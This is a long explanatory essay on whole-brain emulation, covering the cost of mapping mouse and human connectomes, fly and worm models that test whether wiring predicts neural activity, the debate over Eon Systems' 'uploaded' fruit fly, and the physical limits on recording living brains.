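Progress on flies suggests that software can take over more of the proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that learned from people's corrections to the map of the male fly. In one test, it could have provided 90% of the value of guided proofreading at 80% lower cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person about four years. That raised the share of the fly's connectivity captured by the map by only 1.3 percentage points, so many small fragments evidently contribute little each.

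E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random combination of proteins that serves as a barcode. After expansion, coloured antibodies reveal the combination, so pieces with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report a proof of concept in which software matched fragments across gaps in the tissue. This could be especially useful for a human brain, which researchers would have to cut into many blocks before expanding it. But neurons have to make the barcode proteins themselves, so researchers must deliver the genes for them while the cells are alive. This is a drawback for personal emulation, because barcoding couldn't help with a brain that was already preserved.

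### What a mouse connectome would cost

Schons estimates that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mapping mammal brains is more expensive. In rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to be roughly $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

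In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

By 2026 Schons was far more optimistic, describing a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. In the same essay, Schons also estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions and each later one tens of millions. Most of the difference from Wellcome's estimate comes from proofreading. If PATHFINDER really makes proofreading 84 times faster, Wellcome's $7–21 billion for that step falls to $83–250 million, about as much as the imaging. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs brings the total to $280–550 million, which fits Schons's higher estimate. Reaching $100 million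 would also require cheaper imaging, which Schons expects from expansion microscopy.

These are still forecasts. In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger, whose team at Google develops PATHFINDER, wrote that reconstructing entire mammal brains "remains far out of reach".

### Why estimates for a human differ so much

Published estimates and rough calculations put the cost of scanning a human brain at a few billion to about a hundred billion dollars, depending mainly on which microscopes would be used.

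Schons reaches the high end by multiplying the cost of mapping a mouse brain by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for later ones, once the microscopes have been paid for. Estimating the cost of the electron microscopes directly gives a similar figure. If each machine lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years require about 48,000 machines. At $1 million each, plus another $1 million each for maintenance, they would cost about $95 billion. The price per machine is very uncertain, since current models range from about $500,000 to $10 million.

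The low estimate assumes light-sheet microscopes that cost about $175,000 to $250,000 each and combine the speed of today's models with LICONN's resolution. No such microscope exists yet. A one-year scan would need 16,000 of them, for $2.8–4 billion in total, and a four-year scan would need a quarter as many. At LICONN's measured speed, the microscopes would cost tens of billions of dollars, much as they would with electron microscopy.

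Both ends of the range also assume that software does almost all of the proofreading. PATHFINDER would leave 9 million person-years of work, which would cost $450 billion at $50,000 per person-year, far more than the imaging. To bring that below $1 billion, software would have to cut the remaining work by more than another factor of 450. Schons reports that many experts expect software to solve proofreading soon, and rapid progress in AI makes that plausible, but no one has demonstrated it on a whole mammal brain.

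Storage is another large expense. Zanichelli and colleagues cite compression methods that shrink the images by up to 128 times, which would reduce a human brain's data to about 16–22 exabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost $4–5 billion a year, as much as the low estimate for all the microscopes. Buying the storage hardware would be much cheaper.

The cost also depends on how many kinds of molecules the scan has to identify. Antibodies can mark about four to six kinds in one round of imaging, and repeated rounds have reached about 20. If an emulation needed 300 molecular measurements at every synapse, the tissue would need 60 rounds at five measurements per round. Even with the faster optics, that would take about a million microscope-years, and the gel might not survive the repeated washing and staining. Researchers could avoid most of these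 rounds if a few markers were enough to predict the rest. A team working with mice can scan another animal if it discovers it has missed an important molecule, but a personal emulation has only one brain to work from, and the scan destroys it.

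## Does the wiring tell us what a brain will do?

A connectome doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly each neuron responds or which chemicals are adjusting the circuit. If researchers could work all this out from the wiring, a scan of a dead brain might be enough to build an emulation. So far, models built from wiring have predicted activity in some fruit fly circuits surprisingly well, but in the roundworm's nervous system rather badly.

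### The worm

Researchers have had a version of the *C. elegans* connectome since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm, even with better maps and years of modelling. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international project to simulate the whole animal. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the early map had a major gap in the connections of the neurons along the worm's belly, and warns that wiring alone "may not be sufficient" to understand a nervous system.

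In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested directly how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural activity. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed light at one neuron and watched the others. Across 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

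In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass, but for many of them, the measurements indicated that no signal got through.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so the team built a model that included every path through the connectome. It used synapse counts as connection strengths and gene expression to decide which connections were excitatory (making the next neuron more active) or inhibitory (making it less active). On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the measured responses, the model scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The team then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every existing connection, without adding any. Agreement improved but was still poor.

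Activity differs from what the wiring predicts partly because neurons also signal without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. One neuron, RID, has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. In mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally, three of the strongest mismatches with the wiring shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, sometimes in less than a second.

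These results may overstate the problem for other animals. Neuropeptides travel only a short distance in a worm, and they may be slower or weaker in a large brain. The engineered worms were also unusually sluggish, and the model's assumptions about timing could be wrong. Still, the worm's connectome is the oldest and most thoroughly studied, and predictions from it were poor even after the team fitted the strength of every connection.

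A model can reproduce some of the worm's behaviour despite this. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* presents BAAIWorm, which combines 136 detailed neurons with a simulated body. The simulated worm zigzags towards a target much like a real worm. But the network the team first assembled from anatomical data had no realistic activity until they adjusted the strengths and signs of its connections. BAAIWorm therefore shows that a network with the worm's wiring can produce this movement, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the movement from the wiring.

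### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with much simpler neurons. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly's brain and used the same equations for every one. Their model is of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire, in which a neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold:

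dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The input from other neurons, g, fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

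When one neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by

w = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses.

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter, which software infers from the electron microscope images. The team treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.

The team tuned only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would produce about 80% of the maximum activity in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). With these equations, a single synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, so it takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

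The team compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. Of these predictions, 106 were tested in one set of experiments, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron and watched for the proboscis movement that MN9 controls. The model predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right about 92. Its accuracy on the other 58 predictions was 84%.

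Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Researchers had thought that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons had similar numbers of synapses onto a neuron involved in grooming, but the model correctly predicted that only one group would activate that neuron strongly.

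The exact wiring mattered. The sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The tuned number mattered much less, since raising or lowering it by 30% still left 85–88% of the predictions correct.

The errors mostly involved things the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting them has no effect. In a real fly, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but the model didn't predict this. Its prediction was also wrong for a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be right and trust it mainly for broad comparisons, such as whether a bitter taste reduces the response to sugar.

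### Adding a task

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used training to estimate the missing numbers. Its model of the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system had 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome determined which neurons connected and through how many synapses, so training had to find only 734 numbers: the response speed and resting voltage of each cell type, and the strength of one synapse between each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, training would have had to find over a million.

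They trained the fly network on video clips until a second, smaller network could estimate from the fly network's activity how things in the clips were moving. The smaller network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly network had to compare past and present images.

The training used no recordings from real flies, so the team could test the network against published recordings from 26 studies. They trained 50 versions of the network and focused on the ten that detected motion best. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the ten networks' typical prediction was right for all 32. The networks also identified the two families of cells known to detect the direction of motion.

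Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the real wiring and random values for the 734 numbers predicted the light and dark preferences well, but not which cells detect direction. Trained networks with only a rough summary of the wiring between cell types did poorly overall. Jakob Macke, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow, but not which route it actually takes.

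Wiring and training together did not fully determine the networks' predictions. For one cell type that detects upward motion in real flies, some of the 50 networks predicted a preference for upward motion, some for downward motion, and some no preference. The upward group performed best on the task, but its average error was less than half a percent lower than the downward group's. Measuring that cell type in a fly would be enough to choose between the groups, and would also correct the predictions for two of the cell types that feed into it, although recordings don't always resolve this much.

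This method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Motion detection is easy to specify and score. But most of a human brain has no single task that anyone could write down, and a task everyone shares wouldn't reveal one person's memories.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Dots representing the neurons of a fly brain flickered beside it. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The posts drew millions of views.

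On 10 March the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, in a loop with four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
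3. The program reads the activity of a few selected neurons, most of which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into coordinated steps. The brain model left out the nerve cord, so the Eon team sent its commands to movement controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies, and these controllers moved the legs. Activity in one pair of neurons set the walking speed, for example, and two other pairs steered. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the movement. They also included Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but described its activity as "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

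*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, sets out the main objections. Carboncopies points out that a body with built-in controllers for walking and grooming can hide errors in the brain model, because the controllers turn even badly timed signals into smooth steps. The virtual world also presented one simple task after another, so the fly may never have had to make a real choice. Carboncopies argues that the right test of an emulation is whether its internal activity matches that of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

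In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm brain to a fly's body to illustrate the problem. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs. A randomly connected network could have replaced the worm brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial network that controlled the legs. According to The Transmitter, Brunton posted the work in response to Eon's announcement. Reviewers welcomed the paper as a counterpoint to sensationalism, but thought it should have been more rigorous.

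The comparison isn't exact. Eon did not train a network to find any pattern of brain activity that would make the legs work, and its feeding and grooming commands came from pathways that Shiu and colleagues had tested in real flies. But those tests came before the video, and the video itself added little evidence. A short program that made the simulated fly groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk could have produced much the same scene. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist describes rebuilding part of what appears to be the same demo in about three days, partly out of annoyance that the company had released no code.

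Eon was much more careful in its technical account than in the announcement. It called the fly a work in progress and acknowledged that hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing and that the links between brain and body were partly arbitrary. It also cautioned that the results did not prove "that structure alone is sufficient" to recover everything a fly does. Andregg defended the word "uploaded" by telling The Verge that he thought of uploading as having different levels. By that standard, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial upload in 2024, before anyone gave it a body. Eon's fly falls well short of emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom defined it, because the causes of its leg movements are nothing like those in a real fly.

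### Models with a nerve cord

The male fly connectome, released in September 2026, gave modellers the nerve-cord circuits that Eon's fly lacked. Hobbyists quickly connected it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) described one project in which the fly network played Doom and another in which it steered Super Mario but repeatedly ran him into walls. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind several of these demos and found that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demo had trained the network so heavily on one song that it barely used its visual input. Other projects added so much training that the connectome hardly affected the result.

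A better test of whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and see what changes. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with the leg circuits from the new male connectome and from an earlier map of another male's nerve cord. They compared each real network with 30 rewired versions that kept some of its general features, such as the number of connections. They tuned only three overall settings, in the same way for every network.

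Rhythmic activity was common. Of the 30 rewired versions, 9 in one comparison and 14 in the other were at least as rhythmic as the real network. But the real wiring coordinated opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, better than any rewired version did. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the new connectome scored 0.31, and none of its rewired versions exceeded 0.15. The older connectome scored 0.17, and its rewired versions scored at most 0.08.

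In the simulation, the motor neurons of opposing muscles alternated because neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons also tend to inhibit the other's, through an intermediate neuron. Swapping inputs between opposing muscles eliminated the alternation, even when each motor neuron received almost the same total input as before. The simulation didn't include a body, so it doesn't show that these circuits could make a fly walk.

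In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) added a simulated body, NeuroMechFly. They used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept Shiu and colleagues' settings without further training. Two fixed rules linked the network to the body. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and the other turned the activity of motor neurons and a few steering neurons into steps and turns.

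They then placed 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 sources of odour.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's number of connections unchanged | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

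This is much stronger evidence than Eon's video, because the same body and the same rules failed when the wiring was wrong. But the team still had to write the rule for walking, and that rule made the simulated fly turn the wrong way in response to a steering neuron called DNa02. Activating DNa02 increased the drive to the legs on the neuron's own side, which turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

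Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways outside the body. Experiments had already shown what these pathways do. Seven behaved as expected with the real wiring and stopped working when the team rewired the network. Signals generally got through if a pathway supplied at least 2% of its target's input.

Some of the failures show what the map lacks. An escape neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's jump partly through electrical junctions, which don't appear in the connectome. With only the map's 13 chemical synapses, the signal died out. It got through once the team added an electrical connection by hand, equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side.

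The model's sense of smell was also unrealistic. In a real fly, 5–10% of one group of neurons in the mushroom body respond to an odour. In the model, 68% responded, whichever odour the team presented, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. To get realistic activity, the team had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. The software that infers transmitters had also misclassified an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory. And since a connectome contains no rules for learning, the team had to add a learning rule before the simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour.

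The wiring of a fly can therefore predict which neurons will drive a simple response, and even support navigation, when the pathways are strong and the transmitters are known. Nobody has shown that wiring alone can predict how a fly's behaviour changes with hunger, past experience or ongoing brain activity. Human brains may be harder still, because wiring is very similar between flies, while Mineault notes that learning has a larger role in shaping the mammalian cortex.

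Shiu and colleagues tested their model on living flies, but not on the fly that had supplied the wiring, because mapping its brain had killed it. Their successes therefore concern what flies have in common, not how one fly differs from another, and those differences matter especially for personal emulation. To find out whether a connectome also predicts them, researchers would have to record an animal's behaviour and brain activity first, then map its brain and see whether the model matches that animal better than it matches others.

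## What must be recorded from living brains?

Modellers need recordings of brain activity to set the values that images of dead tissue don't show, such as how much input a neuron needs before it fires. They also need recordings to test the finished model. Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and physical limits may prevent it for a long time, so plans for emulating a human brain rely on much less complete recordings.

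### How much data a whole brain produces

One way to measure a recording is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of times per second that each one is sampled. Zanichelli and colleagues count at most 200 samples a second, a compromise between fast electrodes and slower microscopes. At that rate, complete recordings would produce:

Mouse: 70 million × 200 = 14 billion samples per second

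H: 86 billion × 200 ≈ 17 trillion samples per second

The best mouse recordings sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million samples per second. Recording a whole mouse brain would require 700 times that rate, and recording a whole human brain would require 860,000 times that rate.

According to Schons, electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, for a total of about 1,000 samples a second. Schons describes the progress since then as 1,000-fold, but an increase from 1,000 samples a second to 20 million is 20,000-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording has improved about 100-fold since 2008. At that pace, recordings would reach the mouse rate around 2050 and the human rate around 2075, assuming no physical limit prevents it.

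Even 200 samples a second could miss important details. A spike lasts about two milliseconds, and its exact timing can affect how synapses change. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, therefore assume 1,000 samples a second, each recording whether the neuron fired. Most of the answers are "no", so the data compress well. If p is the chance of a spike in one sample, each neuron produces

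H = 1,000 × [−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)] bits per second.

A neuron that fires five times a second has p = 0.005, which gives about 45 bits per second. Recording 86 billion such neurons would produce about 4 × 10^12 bits per second. After half an hour, the recording would be as large as the 0.9-petabyte file that lists every synapse and its strength.

Nobody knows how many hours of recording an emulation would need. One project described by Zanichelli and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the worms' future activity. The predictions were accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. If errors kept shrinking with more data as they had so far, accurate predictions for 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks had no information about the worms' wiring, and including it might reduce the amount of data needed.

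### Electrodes and microscopes

Electrodes pick up the voltage changes that nearby neurons cause when they fire. They are fast enough to catch every spike, but they damage the tissue they pass through. Each electrode also picks up signals from several neurons at once, so software has to match each spike to the neuron that produced it.

For calcium imaging, researchers genetically engineer neurons to make a fluorescent protein. When a neuron is active, calcium flows in and the protein glows, which a microscope can film. This method records far more neurons than electrodes do, but the glow is an indirect sign of firing and often changes too slowly to distinguish individual spikes.

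Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage. It can show single spikes in many neurons at once, but the signals are weaker and recordings are short.

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Samples per second | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Hundreds to several thousand | 10,000–40,000 | Up to 18 months with implants in primates |
| Calcium imaging | About a million in mouse cortex | Usually 1–30 | Minutes to hours |
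| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands in larval zebrafish | Up to hundreds | Often very short, such as 30–60 seconds in worms |

No recording has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest have captured about 80% in larval zebrafish and about 50% in worms. Worms have far fewer neurons than zebrafish, but their heads bend and swing so quickly that software loses track of individual cells. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in small areas of the brain during medical treatment.

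These methods also miss most chemical signals. The brain uses hundreds of neurotransmitters and neuromodulators, and sensors exist for only some of them. Researchers who fit a model only to electrical activity could wrongly attribute the effects of these chemicals to synapses.

### Physical limits

Marblestone and colleagues examined the physical limits on recording from a mouse brain, which has about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. They assumed that the recording equipment could take up at most 1% of the brain's volume and warm it by at most 2 °C. Because blood carries heat away, the temperature limit allows about 40 milliwatts of extra heat, compared with the roughly 15 milliwatts the brain itself uses. They describe both limits as first approximations.

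For electrodes, the main problem is range. The voltage from a spike falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 28 micrometres or so. If the signal right beside a neuron is 100 times stronger than the background noise, the noise drowns it out at a distance of

28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres.

About 130,000 electrodes would be enough to put every neuron in a mouse brain within range of at least one. But each electrode would pick up about 800 neurons, many of them too faintly to tell apart. Marblestone and colleagues suggest 100 neurons per electrode as a practical limit. If 100 neurons each fire five times a second and each spike lasts two milliseconds, one spike is in progress at any moment on average. With more neurons, the spikes would constantly overlap. At that limit, a mouse brain needs 750,000 electrodes. The software of 2013 could separate the signals of about ten neurons per electrode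 at best, which raises the number to 7.5 million. If each of those electrodes had its own wire five millimetres long, the wires would have to be less than 0.4 micrometres thick to fit within 1% of the brain's volume.

Wireless sensors would still face the volume limit. In his interview with MIRI, Koene recommended developing free-floating sensors and mentioned a prototype 126 micrometres across. If these were cubes, 750,000 would take up about 1,500 cubic millimetres, more than three times the volume of the mouse's brain. Only about 2,000 would fit within the 1% limit. Heat is another obstacle, since electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient to record a whole mouse brain from inside.

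Microscopes can record neurons without touching them, but brain tissue scatters visible and near-infrared light within about 25 to 200 micrometres. Two-photon microscopes reach deeper, but the light needed to make fluorescent proteins glow in every neuron of a mouse brain would overheat the brain in all but very short experiments, unless the proteins responded far more strongly to the light. Marblestone and colleagues discuss possible ways round these limits, including optical devices implanted in the brain and molecules that would write a neuron's activity into a strand of DNA. They conclude that every existing method needs to improve by several orders of magnitude, but they do not rule out whole-brain recording.

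Some of those improvements have since been made. In 2013 electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once, and microscopes could record up to a few thousand in a moving mouse. Electrodes can now record several thousand and microscopes a million, though that million are all in the cortex, near the surface. Recording deep in the brain remains the main difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to be extremely hard for the foreseeable future, and Schons thinks the same of any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth the size of a human brain.

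### Different circuits can give the same recordings

Even a perfect recording of every neuron might not reveal how a circuit works. Suppose researchers record three neurons, A, B and C, and always see the same pattern: B repeats A's activity one millisecond later, and C repeats it two milliseconds later. At least two circuits would produce this pattern:

Chain: B(t) = A(t − 1), C(t) = B(t − 1)

Fork: B(t) = A(t − 1), C(t) = A(t − 2)

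In the chain, neuron A drives B, and B drives C. In the fork, A drives both B and C directly, but the fibre to C is slower. The two circuits produce identical recordings, however long the recordings last. But if researchers silence B, C stops firing in the chain and keeps firing as normal in the fork.

Many mixtures of the two circuits also fit:

C(t) = w × B(t − 1) + (1 − w) × A(t − 2)

Here w can be any number from 0 to 1. A wiring map would show whether A connects directly to C, but if both A and B do, the map can't determine the exact value of w. Silencing B would reveal it, because C's activity would fall by the fraction w. In real brains, neurons also fire somewhat randomly, so B's random variations might show up in C and reveal w if the recording were precise enough to detect them.

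Unrecorded neurons make the problem worse, since a hidden neuron that drives both B and C can make it look as if one drives the other. According to Sheng (2026), a primary obstacle to inferring connections from activity is that recordings capture only a small share of neurons.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested how serious this problem is on a simulated zebrafish whose circuit the team knew exactly. The circuit had 36 units and made the fish turn and swim in response to moving stripes. The team recorded 400 seconds of activity under four patterns of motion and gave the recordings from three of them to an AI system, which wrote and tested hundreds of candidate models. The best model's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but it did badly on the fourth pattern. It also got the circuit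 wrong, predicting the activity of one group of units mostly from their own past when they were responding to signals from an earlier stage of visual processing.

The team then repeated the search, this time specifying which connections existed but not how strong they were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best of the new models handled the fourth pattern much better and recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections. Its errors in estimating how one unit influenced another were over 30 times smaller. This suggests that wiring and activity together can reveal synaptic strengths that neither reveals alone. A real brain would be much harder to model, since the recordings in this test had no noise or missing units. The team had also told the AI system how the circuit was organised into stages, which might not be obvious from a connectome alone.

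### Recording fewer neurons

If the wiring is known, researchers may not have to record every neuron. In the conference abstract *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stood in for a real brain. The student network had the same wiring but didn't start with the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

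The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but failed without the wiring. The number of neurons Beiran and Litwin-Kumar had to record depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. For example, the neurons that track which way a fly is facing mostly represent a single angle, so a couple of numbers can describe much of their joint activity, however many neurons there are. The test networks included this system and a movement circuit from a fly larva. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record.

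For emulation, this is one of the more hopeful results. If it holds in mammals, modellers might be able to infer a great deal about millions of neurons by recording a few thousand well-chosen ones. But the student had an accurate map of the teacher's connections and used the same kind of equations, and modellers may not have either advantage with a real brain. An emulation would also have to do much better than "well above chance". Nobody knows the dimensionality of a human brain's activity across everything a person can do. An hour of recording might include few of the patterns involved in a person's memories, because the person wouldn't recall most of those memories during that hour.

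Researchers can stimulate neurons as well as watch them. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring the "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron's activity affects every other neuron. Randi and colleagues' worm experiments produced a partial one. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a more ambitious 2023 proposal to work out how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

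Larger brains would take far longer. At Randi and colleagues' pace of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each neuron once would take 48 days for a fly brain, 67 years for a mouse brain and 82,000 years for a human brain. Researchers could save time by stimulating several distant neurons at once, or by using the wiring to choose the most informative targets, as Zanichelli and colleagues suggest. But researchers who rely on the wiring could miss influences that don't pass through synapses, like the neuropeptide signals in the worm. Stimulating neurons one at a time would also miss cells that respond only when two inputs arrive together.

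Koene prefers to divide the brain into small pieces and work out how each piece turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He cites Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which models the region's input and output spikes, as an early example. Smaller pieces leave fewer possible explanations for the same recordings, but researchers would need to record the signals at every boundary between pieces.

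### Recording and mapping the same brain

To learn how wiring and activity fit together, researchers have to record an animal's brain and then map the same brain.

One such project, MICrONS, produced the partly proofread cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers recorded the tissue with calcium imaging before mapping it. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* reports that nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons have both kinds of data. That is about a tenth of the neurons in the block and less than 0.02% of those in a mouse brain. Many of the block's inputs also come from neurons outside it, so anyone modelling the block has to guess part of what drives its activity.

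A larval zebrafish avoids this problem because its brain is small and transparent enough to film whole. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) recorded a six-day-old fish for two hours while it watched nine kinds of visual display. The team held the fish's head still but left its tail free, and moved the display in response to its attempts to swim. They identified 71,721 neurons and measured each one every 0.914 seconds, or about 78,000 samples a second in total. At the standard of 200 samples per neuron per second, a brain of 100,000 neurons would need 20 million. Afterwards, the team imaged the same brain with an electron microscope.

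ZAPBench also tests how well models forecast neural activity. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and predicts the next 30 seconds for every neuron. The team compared several models with two simple baselines. One predicted that each neuron would stay at its recent average, and the other predicted that neuron's average response to the same display.

Most models beat these baselines overall, but not by enough to suggest they had captured how the brain works. Given only four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the test runs (53 of 120) beat the average-response baseline at the end of the 30 seconds. Given four minutes, a simple model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as models that could also use the other neurons' activity. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and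 memory. The team doesn't know how much of the remaining error is unavoidable, since brains are partly random and the fish was sensing things that nobody measured.

Such scores can also rank a correct model below a crude one if the models receive no sensory input. When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the simulated zebrafish's true circuit no information about what the fish was seeing, its predictions were worse than assuming that activity would stay the same. Without input, the circuit settled to rest, while the fish's brain stayed active because the fish was still watching the stripes. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest using the connectome to find the sensory neurons, giving models the recorded activity of those neurons, and scoring predictions for the rest. They also recommend testing models on types of stimulus that were not in the training data.

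The ZAPBench models didn't use a map of the fish's wiring, which the team was still proofreading. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes later forecasting programs, including one that learned a substitute for the missing wiring from the neural activity. Once the map is finished, researchers can check whether such substitutes resemble it and whether using the real wiring improves the forecasts.

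### Predicting activity from a dead brain

If recording a whole human brain remains infeasible, the main alternative is to predict how neurons behave from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in worms, flies and larval zebrafish. Researchers would record and stimulate the neurons of many animals, then map their wiring and label important molecules in the same brains. With enough examples, a model might learn to estimate a neuron's firing threshold or a synapse's strength from its shape and molecules. Researchers would test the model on animals not used to train it, improve it with sparser data from mice, and eventually apply it to a scanned human brain.

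The fly models built from wiring suggest that part of this plan can work, since they predicted many responses without recordings from the mapped flies. But Zanichelli and colleagues call predicting function from structure an unsolved problem, and Schons describes the approach as speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Schons thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. The paired zebrafish dataset alone has taken hundreds of trial-and-error attempts and cost more than $10 million since 2019, though later datasets should be cheaper.

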